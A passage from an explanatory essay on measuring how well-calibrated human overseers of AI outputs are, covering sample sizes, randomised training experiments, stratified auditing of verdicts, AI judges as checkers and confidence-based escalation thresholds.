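| 20% | 360 | £64,800 |
| 5% | 1,440 | £259,200 |
| 1% | 7,200 | £1,296,000 |

Rare errors also make discrimination harder to measure. If confidence carries no information, 1,000 independent verdicts give an AUC within about 0.04 of 0.5 when 500 are wrong, but only within about 0.08 when 50 are wrong.

Researchers can save money by planting errors, but then the result depends on which errors they invent. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people resolved 8% of the silent defects on one task and 75% on another. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 on 34 (79%) of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect. That is worrying, but each person faced only two silent defects, so the study can't show which people were less confident when they were wrong. Ratings of thoroughness may be more useful. The 16 people who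 resolved one defect and missed the other said they had checked the resolved task more thoroughly, by an average of 0.93 points on a five-point scale.

Testing whether weaker overseers are more overconfident requires the most overseers. Suppose true hit rates again have a standard deviation of 10 points around 70%, and overconfidence is unrelated to skill. The table shows how many overseers are needed to estimate the corrected slope to within 0.1 if one batch of outputs is used to measure skill and another to measure overconfidence.

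| Outputs per batch | If equally skilled people state the same average confidence | If their average confidence varies by 10 points (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 770 people | 1,540 people |
| 100 | 90 | 550 |

The last column is more realistic because some people are surer of themselves than others. A firm with a dozen reviewers could therefore find out whether they are badly overconfident on average, but it could not show that the weaker reviewers are more overconfident because they are weaker.

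### Changing the training, the feedback or the AI

Randomised experiments avoid many of these problems. If researchers randomly assign overseers to training or a control group, then practice, regression to the mean, hard outputs and errors in the answer key should affect both groups about equally. The difference between the groups then shows the effect of the training.

The coding experiment shows why the control group matters. Everyone saw their results after the first three tasks. The share of silent defects that people resolved then rose from 28% to 51%, while average confidence on those tasks barely changed. Because nobody did the second round without feedback, the rise could have come from the feedback, from practice with the agent or from knowing that silent defects existed. *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration* (Martin and Mandel, 2025)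 reports another experiment on feedback, in which one group received a score after every judgment and learned after each block how over- or underconfident they had been. Neither this training nor a simpler version improved calibration.

A control group doesn't cancel an artefact that the treatment itself changes. Suppose confidence rises by half a point for each point of skill, with or without training. In the control group, as in the earlier split-half example, the accuracy scores have a reliability of 0.5, and the slope of overconfidence on those scores is −0.75. Training helps the weakest most, so the average hit rate rises from 70% to 80% and the standard deviation falls from 10 points to 5. Reliability then falls to 0.24 and the slope becomes −0.88, so the Dunning–Kruger pattern looks stronger after training even though the link between skill and confidence hasn't changed. Giving people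 an AI can lower reliability in the same way, as in the law-school experiments. Researchers therefore have to correct each group's slope using its own reliability, or compare average overconfidence instead.

Training that raises skill can reduce average overconfidence without improving an overseer's self-knowledge. An overseer who is right 60% of the time and states 75% confidence is 15 points overconfident. If training raises accuracy to 75% and the overseer still states 75% confidence, the overconfidence disappears, but the overseer has learned nothing about which verdicts are wrong. To show that greater skill improves self-knowledge, researchers would also have to find that confidence distinguishes right verdicts from wrong ones better than the higher accuracy alone would explain.

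Varying the AI's accuracy between groups gives a more direct test. Suppose one group of overseers works with an AI that is right 54% of the time, another works with one that is right 89% of the time, and everyone accepts the AI's answers. If both groups are well calibrated, their average confidence should differ by 35 points. If it hardly differs, at least one group must be badly calibrated. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) used these two accuracy levels for an AI that judged whether statements were truthful. But each participant saw only ten statements, so those with the better AI saw about one wrong prediction and had little chance to learn how accurate it was.

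*Learning to Trust* (2026) describes an experiment that kept the AI's accuracy at 50% and randomly varied how its stated confidence related to its errors. Participants who always accepted or always rejected its answers would score no better than chance, so a higher score had to come from learning what the AI's confidence meant. This design isolates learning well, but few firms would use an AI that is wrong half the time, and people may watch a more reliable one less closely.

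### Auditing a sample of verdicts

Once a system is in use, nobody can check every verdict, and many firms check only the doubtful ones. Suppose Ada's firm has 10,000 verdicts, checks the 2,000 with the lowest confidence and finds 1,300 of them right. Because the other 8,000 are unchecked, overall accuracy could be anywhere from 13% to 93%.

Checking a random sample of verdicts at each level of confidence solves this. Suppose the firm checks 200 verdicts, divided among the confidence levels in proportion to the number of verdicts at each.

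| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Checked | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | 8,000 | 160 | 152 (95%) |
| 70–89% | 1,500 | 30 | 21 (70%) |
| Below 70% | 500 | 10 | 5 (50%) |

The estimated accuracy is 0.80 × 95% + 0.15 × 70% + 0.05 × 50%, or 89%. This estimate is unbiased even if the stated confidence is badly calibrated, because confidence is used only to sort the verdicts into groups.

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, tested the method on AI models' confidence in their own answers. With 200 checks, the typical error in estimating GPT-5.5's accuracy was 2.5 percentage points when they divided the checks in proportion to group size and 4.6 when they gave each group the same number. But the proportional split can be the wrong choice for measuring calibration. With ten checks, the estimated hit rate of the lowest group was 50%, plus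 or minus about 31 points. With 67 checks in each group, the margin would be at most 12 points for any group.

A firm might prefer to have another AI check the verdicts. If this AI judge approves a share s of right verdicts, a share α of wrong ones and a share q of all verdicts, then

true accuracy = (q − α) / (s − α)

If an AI judge approves 95% of right verdicts, 40% of wrong ones and 84% of all verdicts, then 80% of the verdicts are right. But people still have to check some verdicts to estimate the first two rates. Choi and colleagues tried 56 pairings of AI judges with other models on a text benchmark. Even under ideal assumptions, only 6 pairings needed fewer human checks than auditing the answers directly, and none did on a benchmark with images. In a calibration study, the judge's approval rates for right and wrong verdicts may also differ between the overseers' confidence levels,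 since an error that convinces an overseer may convince the AI judge too.

A study can detect some miscalibration without an answer key. If two reviewers disagree on 30% of the answers, at least one of them is wrong in each of those cases, so their average accuracy can't exceed 85%. If their confidence averages 95%, they are overconfident by at least 10 points on average. Agreement is much weaker evidence, because reviewers may make the same mistakes.

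Researchers can also test calibration by asking reviewers for their confidence before and after they research the AI's answers. Over a large random sample of answers, reviewers might put the chance that the AI is right at 70% on average before the research and 80% afterwards. The share of correct answers is the same both times, so at least one of these averages must be wrong.

### Does an overseer need a calibrated number?

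One could object that a firm only needs reviewers to escalate the right cases, whatever percentages they write. At the costs given in the first section, the firm should escalate any verdict with more than a 20% chance of being wrong. A reviewer who states 95% confidence in verdicts that are right 85% of the time is overconfident by 10 points, but a 15% chance of error is still below that threshold, so the overconfidence doesn't change the decision.

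That changes if a specialist's review costs £90 instead of £180, because the firm should then escalate any verdict with more than a 10% chance of being wrong. The reviewer reports 95% confidence, so the firm doesn't escalate verdicts that it should. At £900 per undetected error, each of these verdicts costs the firm £135 on average, compared with £90 for a review.

Calibrated probabilities can also lead to bad decisions if the threshold is wrong. When Epping and colleagues corrected each person's probabilities for miscalibration, the share of cancerous cells that individuals missed rose from 35–40% to about 60% in the group with few cancerous feedback images. The researchers classified a cell as cancerous only if its probability was above 50%. Where just one cell in five is cancerous, the calibrated probability for a suspicious cell will often be below 50%, so a clinic that fears missed cancers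 should use a lower threshold.

If a reviewer's miscalibration is stable, the firm can correct it by using outputs with known answers to measure how often the reviewer is right when 95% confident. This can't correct poor discrimination. The blood-cell researchers' check on whether corrected probabilities had become more spread out suits this purpose because it tests Blackwell informativeness. If one set of recalibrated judgments is a more spread-out version of another with the same average, it supports decisions that are at least as good at every threshold. Resolution, the measure from the Brier score, doesn't guarantee this, because two sets of judgments with the same resolution can support opposite decisions at some thresholds. A firm whose costs never change can therefore judge reviewers by their decisions alone. If it expects to change its threshold or combine several reviewers' votes,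 it also needs their probabilities and enough checked verdicts to correct those probabilities.
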